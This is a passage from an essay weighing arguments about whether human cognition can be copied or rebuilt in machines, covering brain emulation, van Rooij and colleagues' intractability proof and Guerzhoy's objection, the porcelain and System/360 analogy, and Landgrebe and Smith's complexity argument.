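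| Looking for transistors that switch together | Weak links between pairs, but coordinated activity overall, as in brains | What the coordination was for |
| Averaging activity over regions | Rhythms resembling brain waves | The rhythms were by-products of the computation |
| Testing whether one region's past activity predicts another's | Some real influences, such as registers affecting the accumulator, which holds results | Other real influences, such as the accumulator affecting the registers in *Pitfall* |
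| Reducing all the activity to six patterns | Patterns matching the chip's clock and its switch between reading and writing memory | How it processes instructions |

The removal experiment should worry anyone who studies brain damage. It shows that removing a part can stop one activity even though the part does not exist for that activity. Researchers could mistake the part's purpose even with perfect control over which part they removed.

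An obvious reply is that brains differ from chips. Neurons are noisy, work in parallel and have far more inputs than transistors, and evolution didn't organise them as an engineer would. A brain can also often keep working after losing a cell, while a chip may fail after losing one transistor. Jonas and Kording accept that results from a chip may not carry over to brains, but argue that the chip should have been easier to understand because it has one kind of part, no randomness, and nothing hidden from the experimenter.

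I am more persuaded by the objection that Jonas and Kording applied standard methods to only three games, each just starting up. A good experimenter would run simpler programs, such as one that repeatedly adds two numbers, and look for the parts involved. Jonas and Kording agree that this could have made the removals more informative, but point out that it is hard to get an animal to use just one mental operation. They also say that testing an idea about the chip's structure would be fairly easy if someone already had the right idea. This fits Gershman's argument that scientists need some idea of what to look for.

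Language models pose a similar problem. The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* notes that engineers know every connection in ChatGPT, but this hasn't given them an immediate or deep understanding of how it works.

The experiment offers more hope for emulating a brain than for understanding one. The simulated chip ran real games because the researchers had its wiring and knew how a transistor responds to its inputs. They didn't need to work out the chip's organisation from the recordings. Emulating a brain would likewise require its wiring and knowledge of how its cells respond to their inputs, but those cells are much more varied than transistors and much harder to measure.

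### One behaviour, many mechanisms

Suppose a shop door slides open whenever a customer approaches. A pressure mat, a camera, or someone inside pressing a button might be opening it. You can't tell which by watching customers walk in, because the door would open in all three cases. Watching a cat approach might help, since it may be too light to trigger the mat.

Even if a brain model produces realistic activity, its settings may differ from the animal's. In 2004 Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated about 20 million versions of a small circuit that controls rhythmic movements in a crustacean's stomach. They gave the cells and connections different strengths in each version, and more than 400,000 versions produced a realistic rhythm.

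In *The digital sphinx*, Bing Wen Brunton's group at the University of Washington connected a model of the worm's 302 neurons to a virtual fly's body. They left the worm's network unchanged and trained artificial networks to translate between it and the body. The fly learned to walk, although worms have no legs. The researchers think a random network would have worked as well as the worm's, because only the translating networks learned anything.

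They didn't test this, and reviewers asked them to try random and shuffled networks. One reviewer noted that worms wriggle rhythmically, so the worm's network might have supplied a useful rhythm. Even so, the model shows that walking realistically is weak evidence that the brain behind it is realistic.

Researchers can narrow down the possible mechanisms by recording inside the brain, disturbing particular cells, and testing the model in situations they didn't use to build it. A different mechanism may not matter in a machine that only has to win at chess, but it matters in an emulation. A model that matches a person in familiar situations may behave differently from that person in new ones, and nobody would understand the model well enough to predict when.

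### Would the copy outperform the original?

A perfect copy of an accountant's brain, running at normal speed, would be about as good at accounting as she is. Chalmers argues more generally that engineers can often improve a learning program by improving its learning method, but that beyond a certain point, making an emulation more accurate doesn't make it more intelligent. He therefore thinks emulation alone wouldn't take AI beyond human intelligence, though faster hardware, large groups of copies or changes to the copies might.

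A copied brain would think faster than the original only if a computer could run the model faster than the brain works. This may be possible eventually, since electronic circuits switch far faster than neurons fire, but detailed simulations are often slow. Jonas and Kording's simulated chip was too slow to play its games for any useful length of time. In 2025 researchers in Japan and at the Allen Institute ran a simplified model of a whole mouse cortex on the supercomputer Fugaku, and each second of brain activity took up to 32 seconds to simulate.

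A copy of the accountant that ran ten times faster could finish a 40-hour audit in four hours, and would easily beat her under a deadline. With no time limit, it might give the same answers as she would. It would still have to wait for clients to send their receipts.

Making more copies needs more computers but no further discoveries. Griffiths listed our inability to copy one brain's contents into another as one of the limits that shape human thought, and emulation would remove it. A hospital could copy its best diagnostician for every ward, and the copies would outperform the average doctor but not the original. Several copies could also judge the same case and average their answers, but as with Goldberg's clinicians, averaging wouldn't correct mistakes they all shared.

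Editing could take a copy further beyond its original, but it is the hardest of the three. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* predicts that an uploaded person would become very powerful by thinking fast and modifying their own mind. Hardware can provide the speed, but someone has to know what to change for the modifications to be useful. To enlarge a copy's memory, for example, someone would have to decide which of 86 billion neurons to alter, and the microprocessor experiment shows that complete access to a system may reveal little about how it works.

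Researchers could instead use trial and error, altering a copy, testing it, and keeping the change if its scores improved, even without knowing why it helped. That would require good tests and enough computing power to run many simulated human brains. Engineers already improve ordinary neural networks this way, without first paying to map a brain.

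## Arguments that human cognition cannot be re-engineered

Some researchers argue that nobody will rebuild human cognition in a machine, whether by copying a brain, programming a theory or training a network. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make the most formal argument. They accept that thinking is a form of computation, so a computer could do it in principle. But they claim to have proved that finding the right program would take an impossibly long time.

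### Learning to act like a person

The proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build a machine that behaves like a person. She can collect examples of human behaviour, each pairing a situation with something a person did in it. One example might be a person looking at her watch when a stranger asks for the time. The examples contain no errors, and Dr. Ingenia can use any learning method, including methods nobody has invented yet.

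Van Rooij and colleagues call her task AI-by-Learning. She has to find a program, no longer than some limit K, that meets this condition:

probability of an acceptable response ≥ |Bₛ| / |B| + ε(n)

Here |B| is the number of possible responses, and |Bₛ| is the number that people might give in situation s, so the fraction is the success rate of a random guess. A situation's description is n bits long. The margin over chance, ε(n), can be small but not negligible, meaning it must stay above 1/n^d for some fixed number d.

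If only one of four possible responses is acceptable, a guess is right 25% of the time. If each situation is described in n = 100 bits and a program must beat guessing by 1/n², it only has to be right 25.01% of the time. Dr. Ingenia can even fail on most attempts to find such a program, as long as her chance of success isn't negligible. Van Rooij and colleagues deliberately set these requirements low. They reason that if even this task is infeasible, the task facing real engineers, who have messier data and higher standards, must be infeasible too.

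"Infeasible" here means intractable. A problem of size n is tractable if some method can solve it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n³. When n is 100, n³ is a million steps, which a computer finishes almost at once. A method that needs 2ⁿ steps would take about 40 trillion years for the same problem size at a billion steps a second.

Strictly, the theorem is that AI-by-Learning is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for it would also give a fast method for a large family of other problems, such as deciding whether a school timetable can avoid every clash. Nobody has proved that such methods don't exist, but most computer scientists believe they don't.

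### How the proof works

The proof is a reduction. It shows that anyone who could solve AI-by-Learning quickly could also quickly solve Perfect-vs-Chance, a problem already known to be hard.

In Perfect-vs-Chance, the solver can draw samples, each a string of n bits with a label of 0 or 1. The solver also knows that one of two things is true:

- Some efficient program, no longer than a limit k, gives the right label every time.
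- No program of that length does better than guessing, except by a negligible amount.

The task is to tell whether a set of labels is random or was produced by a short program. Labels produced by a short program can look random, much as an encrypted message looks random to anyone without the key. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that the problem is intractable.

The reduction goes like this:

1. Suppose Dr. Ingenia has a fast method for AI-by-Learning.
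2. Give her method samples from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating the strings as situations and the labels as behaviour, and set K equal to k.
3. Test the program it produces on new samples. Repeat this several times and keep the best program.
4. If the best program clearly beats guessing, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.

If a perfect program exists, at least one run of the method should find something better than guessing, and if none exists, there is nothing to find. The answer is therefore very likely to be right in both cases. This means Dr. Ingenia's method would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which contradicts Hirahara's result, so she can't have such a method.

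Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy", however human it seems. They apply this conclusion to broad capacities such as language, reasoning and perception, as well as to whole minds.

### Which behaviour is in the samples?

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*, objects to the second step. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a single system with roughly the full range of human abilities.) Dr. Ingenia needed a method that learns from human behaviour, but the proof gives her method strings that could follow any rule. A method that fails on some of those strings might still succeed on human behaviour, just as a locksmith who can't open every lock that someone could design might still be able to open every front door in town.

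The objection concerns the distribution, which is the source of the samples and how often each kind appears. If the distribution can be anything, the theorem shows only that some functions can't be learned from examples, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s. If it has to be human behaviour, the proof doesn't show that the problem is hard. Guerzhoy points out that the paper introduces the distribution as human behaviour, while its appendix requires the method to work for any distribution.

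Human behaviour is far from arbitrary. For instance, people's chess moves follow the rules of chess, so a learner can rule out many possible distributions before seeing any games.

Guerzhoy also shows that the argument would rule out a task machines have already learned. The mathematics stays the same if "sorting ImageNet photographs" replaces "human-like AI", so that task should be intractable too, but AlexNet learned to do it in 2012.

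The theorem requires so little accuracy that other machines have met its requirement on particular kinds of human behaviour. The network that Silver and colleagues trained on human Go games predicted over half of professionals' moves, when a random legal move would usually be wrong. Describing a Go board takes about 570 bits, so the problem is too large for a computer to solve by trying every possibility. Centaur predicts a far broader range of behaviour, covering people's choices in psychology experiments. Van Rooij and colleagues distinguish general human abilities from narrow ones such as chess, where the rules and the board are fixed, but the formal problem doesn't include that distinction.

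The theorem concerns how the difficulty grows in the worst case, so these successes don't refute it. They do suggest that human behaviour isn't the worst case, at least in the fields where engineers have tried to learn it.

### What a repaired proof would need

Guerzhoy doesn't claim that the proof can be repaired, but he says a repair would need a precise definition of "human-like". Without a mathematical description of how people behave, nobody can prove that learning to behave that way is hard.

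Guerzhoy doubts that human behaviour includes functions that are as hard to learn as any, even though people can carry out almost any procedure with pencil and paper. People can't hold many steps in their heads, so they write them down, and the procedure may be much easier for a machine to learn if it is given the written steps. Leaving the steps out could make the problem artificial. For example, a machine can't learn to predict messages that someone encrypts with a secret random key, but nobody would call that a failure to understand people.

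A repaired proof would also have to show that no set of inductive biases, the assumptions built into a learner, suits human behaviour well enough for a machine to learn it. No learner is best at every possible problem, but one whose assumptions suit a particular problem can do very well on it, as convolutional networks did on photographs. Guerzhoy accepts that engineers may never find the right assumptions for human behaviour.

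Children's learning is some evidence that suitable biases exist. Children learn to behave like the people around them in a couple of decades, from far fewer examples than language models get. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce a brain that can do this, so engineers might struggle to match it. But we can't infer from the theorem how hard that would be.

In *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* (2026), van Rooij and Guest repeat that approximating human cognition from data is intractable. They stress that human abilities cover an unlimited range of situations across many domains, from simple to complex. This is a fair description of people, but an unlimited range need not be arbitrary. For example, a short program can solve every addition problem, though there are infinitely many. Human behaviour is much less regular than addition, but its variety alone doesn't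 answer Guerzhoy's objection.

They also say that careful tests, or even common-sense questions, easily expose the decoys. Tests do often find differences between networks and people. Some networks, for example, recognised a cat by the texture of its fur. But these failures can be explained without intractability, because training a network only to label photographs does little to make it see them as a person does.

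The 2024 paper adds that AI systems will be wrong in exponentially many situations. Their error rate could still be low. There are about 10³⁰ possible situations that can be described in 100 bits, so a machine that got only one in a billion of them wrong would still be wrong in about 10²¹ situations.

Van Rooij and colleagues have a stronger case against the claim that human-level AI is inevitable. Knowing that a search is bound to succeed would require a method that is sure to finish in a realistic time, and nobody has shown that they have one. Guerzhoy agrees that there is no proof of inevitability.

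### Engineers who know something about people

Dr. Ingenia starts with only samples, while an engineer who uses findings about cognition also knows something about how people produce their behaviour. Neerlandistiek (2024), reporting on a talk by van Rooij, describes the theorem as holding "without additional assumptions on the class of models". A finding about cognition can supply such an assumption.

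In Lake and colleagues' handwriting program, assumptions about pen strokes made up for much of the missing data. The theorem doesn't rule out such help, nor does it show that anyone will find enough of these assumptions to cover all human behaviour.

Van Rooij and colleagues would probably answer that finding good theories is intractable too. They say that nobody can automate explaining minds, any more than creating them, and they cite earlier proofs. But psychologists have already found some regularities through ordinary research. An engineer can use those without a general method for finding the rest.

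### Does a better machine have to be human-like?

In AI-by-Learning, a response counts as acceptable only if a person might give it. A chess move that no human would consider is therefore a failure, even if it wins the game. A machine that aims to outperform people may need to make such moves. AlphaGo Zero predicted professional players' moves less accurately than a network trained on human games, but played much better.

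Van Rooij and colleagues often write "human-like or human-level" as though the two went together. They nearly do in some tasks, such as comforting a grieving widow or choosing a joke that will work in a wedding speech, because a machine has to know how people will react. But it doesn't have to respond as people usually do, since many people do these tasks badly.

They also argue that engineers couldn't build human cognition one piece at a time. If engineers could quickly build all the pieces and quickly join them together, they would have a quick method for building the whole, which the theorem rules out. The argument depends on the theorem applying to human behaviour. It also matters less to someone who only wants to outperform people at particular tasks, such as choosing antibiotics.

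### Porcelain and mainframes

In *Modern Alchemy*, Guest, Scharfenberg and van Rooij (2025) argue that "reverse engineering" is the wrong way to think about studying the mind. Outside cognitive science, the phrase means recovering the know-how behind something people made. They compare two historical examples.

The first example is porcelain, which potters in the Chinese city of Jingdezhen made for centuries before anyone in Europe could. Europeans bought huge amounts and tried to copy it with glass, soapstone and animal bones. Florence produced a softer imitation in about 1575, and the alchemist Johann Böttger made true porcelain in Saxony in 1708. A few years later, a French missionary, François Xavier d'Entrecolles, sent home letters describing the Chinese potters' methods in detail.

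Guest and colleagues describe this as a search for ingredients and a method that together produce a material with the right properties. Even 50 possible ingredients can form over a quadrillion combinations, before anyone decides how to mix or fire them. But a potter can compare each attempt with the real thing. If a bowl is nearly translucent enough, a slightly different recipe may work.

The second example is the System/360, a family of computers that IBM announced in 1964. The Soviet Union and its allies wanted to run the wide range of software written for it, so they built their own version, the ES EVM, and produced the first machine by 1971. Their engineers relied on general knowledge of computers, legal licences and industrial espionage.

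| | Porcelain | System/360 |
|---|---|---|
| What the copy had to match | The material's properties, such as whiteness | The programs it could run and the results they gave |
| Ways to succeed | Very few recipes | Any number of internal designs |
| How to check the copy | Compare the two materials | Run IBM's programs and apply the principles of computing |
| What a near miss shows | The recipe may need a small change | Often only that something is wrong |
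| Time taken | Centuries | Less than ten years |

The copies of the System/360 didn't need the same parts as the original. One model, the ES-1040, handled instructions in a way that American intelligence analysts couldn't trace to any Western machine. An American company, RCA, also sold computers that accepted the same basic instructions as IBM's but worked quite differently inside.

### Treating the mind as a substance

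According to Guest and colleagues, many cognitive scientists say the mind is a computer but study it in a way that can mislead if it is one. They build a network, measure how well its activity correlates with a brain's, and take a higher correlation as a sign that they are getting closer to the mind's mechanism. But different computers can produce the same behaviour through different mechanisms. For example, a laptop and a much simpler computer can play the same film with different parts. Identical computers can also have very different activity, as when one laptop plays a film and another runs a spreadsheet.

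This is a good criticism of scores such as Brain-Score. Bowers's network that recognised patches of pixels supports it, as does Jonas and Kording's microprocessor, which had transistors whose activity matched the brightness of the screen without controlling it. But Guest and colleagues go too far when they call correlations "utterly misleading" for anyone who thinks the mind is a computer. If two computers are playing the same film, comparing what they store at each moment can give some evidence of whether they use the same method. Interfering with one part of each would give better evidence, much as activating neurons in living flies tested the model from Shiu's group.

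Guest and colleagues think the deeper problem is that nobody engineered the mind. Europeans could get help from people who knew how to make porcelain, and the Soviet engineers could consult IBM's documents. Engineers who copy a computer can also assume that its designers divided it into separate parts for good reasons. Researchers who study the mind have no designers or design documents to consult, and they can't make the same assumption about its parts.

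The lack of a designer makes copying harder but not impossible. Nobody designed vitamin C or the heart and lungs, yet chemists worked out the vitamin's structure and learned to make it in the 1930s, and a heart-lung machine can do the organs' work during surgery. Guest and colleagues could reply that neither is reverse engineering in the strict sense, because people didn't make the originals, but that is an objection to the term and doesn't show that copying can't work. A better reply is that vitamin C and pumping blood are far simpler than thinking, and that chemists and surgeons could say exactly what they needed to reproduce.

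### Builders who don't need an explanation

Van Rooij and colleagues mainly argue against what they call "makeism", a group of beliefs: that engineers can rebuild cognition in a computer, that doing so would explain it, and, in the strongest version, that nobody can explain it without rebuilding it. Many engineers hold only the first belief, and some don't need even that one. They want a machine that gives better answers than people, and they may not care whether they learn anything about people from it.

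The System/360 is an encouraging example for these engineers. Builders of the copies were free to change the parts, and some copies were faster than the original. An engineer who only wants high scores has even more freedom, because the machine doesn't have to run the same programs or make the same mistakes. For example, AlphaGo Zero's builders had no reason to check whether it thought like a human player.

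AI researchers can also learn more from failure than the Soviet engineers could. When a computer wouldn't run IBM's software, the engineers may have had few clues about what to fix. When a neural network gives a wrong answer, researchers can use backpropagation to correct it. This only works if someone can specify what a good answer is, which is easier in Go than in raising a child.

Guest and van Rooij, of Radboud University, illustrated their view of explanation with tide tables. People used these tables to predict high and low water long before they understood what caused the tides, but the tables do not explain the tides. This is a persuasive criticism of Centaur, though a good table is still what a ship's captain needs to get into the harbour.

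The argument matters more to engineers who want to use findings about cognition, because they may copy the wrong feature if they conclude from a high correlation with brain recordings that a network works like a brain. Ablation can reveal the mistake, as it did for the Hierarchical Reasoning Model.

### Is the brain too complex to model?

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith make a different argument in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2023). They think the obstacle is the mathematics of the brain itself. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, lays out their reasoning, which goes roughly like this:

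1. The human brain is a complex system.
2. Nobody can model a complex system well enough to predict what it will do.
3. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the brain in software, which requires such a model.
4. Human-level machine intelligence is therefore impossible.

A complex system, in their sense, has several features that make it hard to model. Averages leave out too much of what it does. Its next step depends on more than its last few steps, as when someone reacts badly to a harmless remark because of a quarrel ten years ago. Errors in a model of it grow exponentially. If an error of one part in a million doubled every second, it would be as large as the quantity being modeled after about 20 seconds.

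Landgrebe and Smith compare human-level AI to a perpetual motion machine, by which they mean that it is mathematically impossible. They give the halting problem as an example of such impossibility. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. A program that could do this would lead to a contradiction, so later inventions can't get around this limit.

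Rapaport replies that they offer no proof of this kind. He separates two claims:

- Nobody currently knows a mathematical method for modelling complex systems.
- No such method can exist.

Rapaport argues that Landgrebe and Smith assert the second claim but support only the first. They write that no "known" type of model fits, or that "existing" mathematics can't do the job, which leaves room for new mathematics. Landgrebe and Smith answer that such mathematics would take a discovery greater than calculus, and that leading physicists have ruled it out. Rapaport points out that people before Newton and Leibniz couldn't have imagined calculus either. The physicists' opinion is some evidence that the discovery will never happen, but it isn't proof.

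This seems right, but the practical difficulty remains. If a detailed model of the brain will take a thousand years of new mathematics, a company that plans to emulate a brain by 2040 will miss that date even if the task is logically possible.

### How accurate does the model have to be?

Rapaport's more useful objection is that an intelligent machine may not need a perfect model of anything. Landgrebe and Smith say self-driving cars need reliability that only a mathematical proof can provide. Human drivers aren't that reliable, and a car that has fewer serious accidents than they do is an improvement, even if it sometimes has one that a person would have avoided.

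He adds that every useful model leaves things out. A balloonist who had to track every atom of gas in her balloon could never fly. People cope with a complicated world despite having a very incomplete picture of it, so it isn't clear why machines would need a complete one.

Weather forecasting is a good test because the atmosphere is a complex system by almost any definition. Forecasters can't say whether it will rain on a particular afternoon two months from now, but tomorrow's forecast is usually reliable enough to plan around. In 2023 Google DeepMind reported that GraphCast, a network trained on decades of weather records, beat a leading conventional forecasting system on about 90% of the measures it tested. People find both systems useful even though they make mistakes.

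Progress in language models has undermined Landgrebe and Smith's claim that nobody could even begin to collect enough data to train a network to respond suitably in any conversation. Rapaport thought in 2023 that ChatGPT arguably already did this, although he didn't think it understood what it wrote. Language models have improved a great deal since then. They still give some unsuitable answers, but so do people, especially in the emergencies that Landgrebe and Smith use as an example.

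The third step of Landgrebe and Smith's argument is also doubtful. They assume that engineers have to emulate a brain to get human-level intelligence, but Rapaport thinks engineers could reproduce what the brain does by other means. None of the machines that have beaten people at chess, Go or mathematics contains a detailed model of a brain. Landgrebe and Smith could accept these results, because they argue against general intelligence and allow for machines that do one task well.

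Their point about growing errors applies most directly to brain emulation. A simulated accountant's thoughts would soon differ from the original's, because tiny differences between them would grow. But the original accountant's thoughts would also have gone differently if she had slept badly or drunk another coffee, and she could still have done the accounts. Chalmers asks only that an emulation reproduce approximate patterns of behaviour, so it could think different thoughts from the original and still be just as good at her job.
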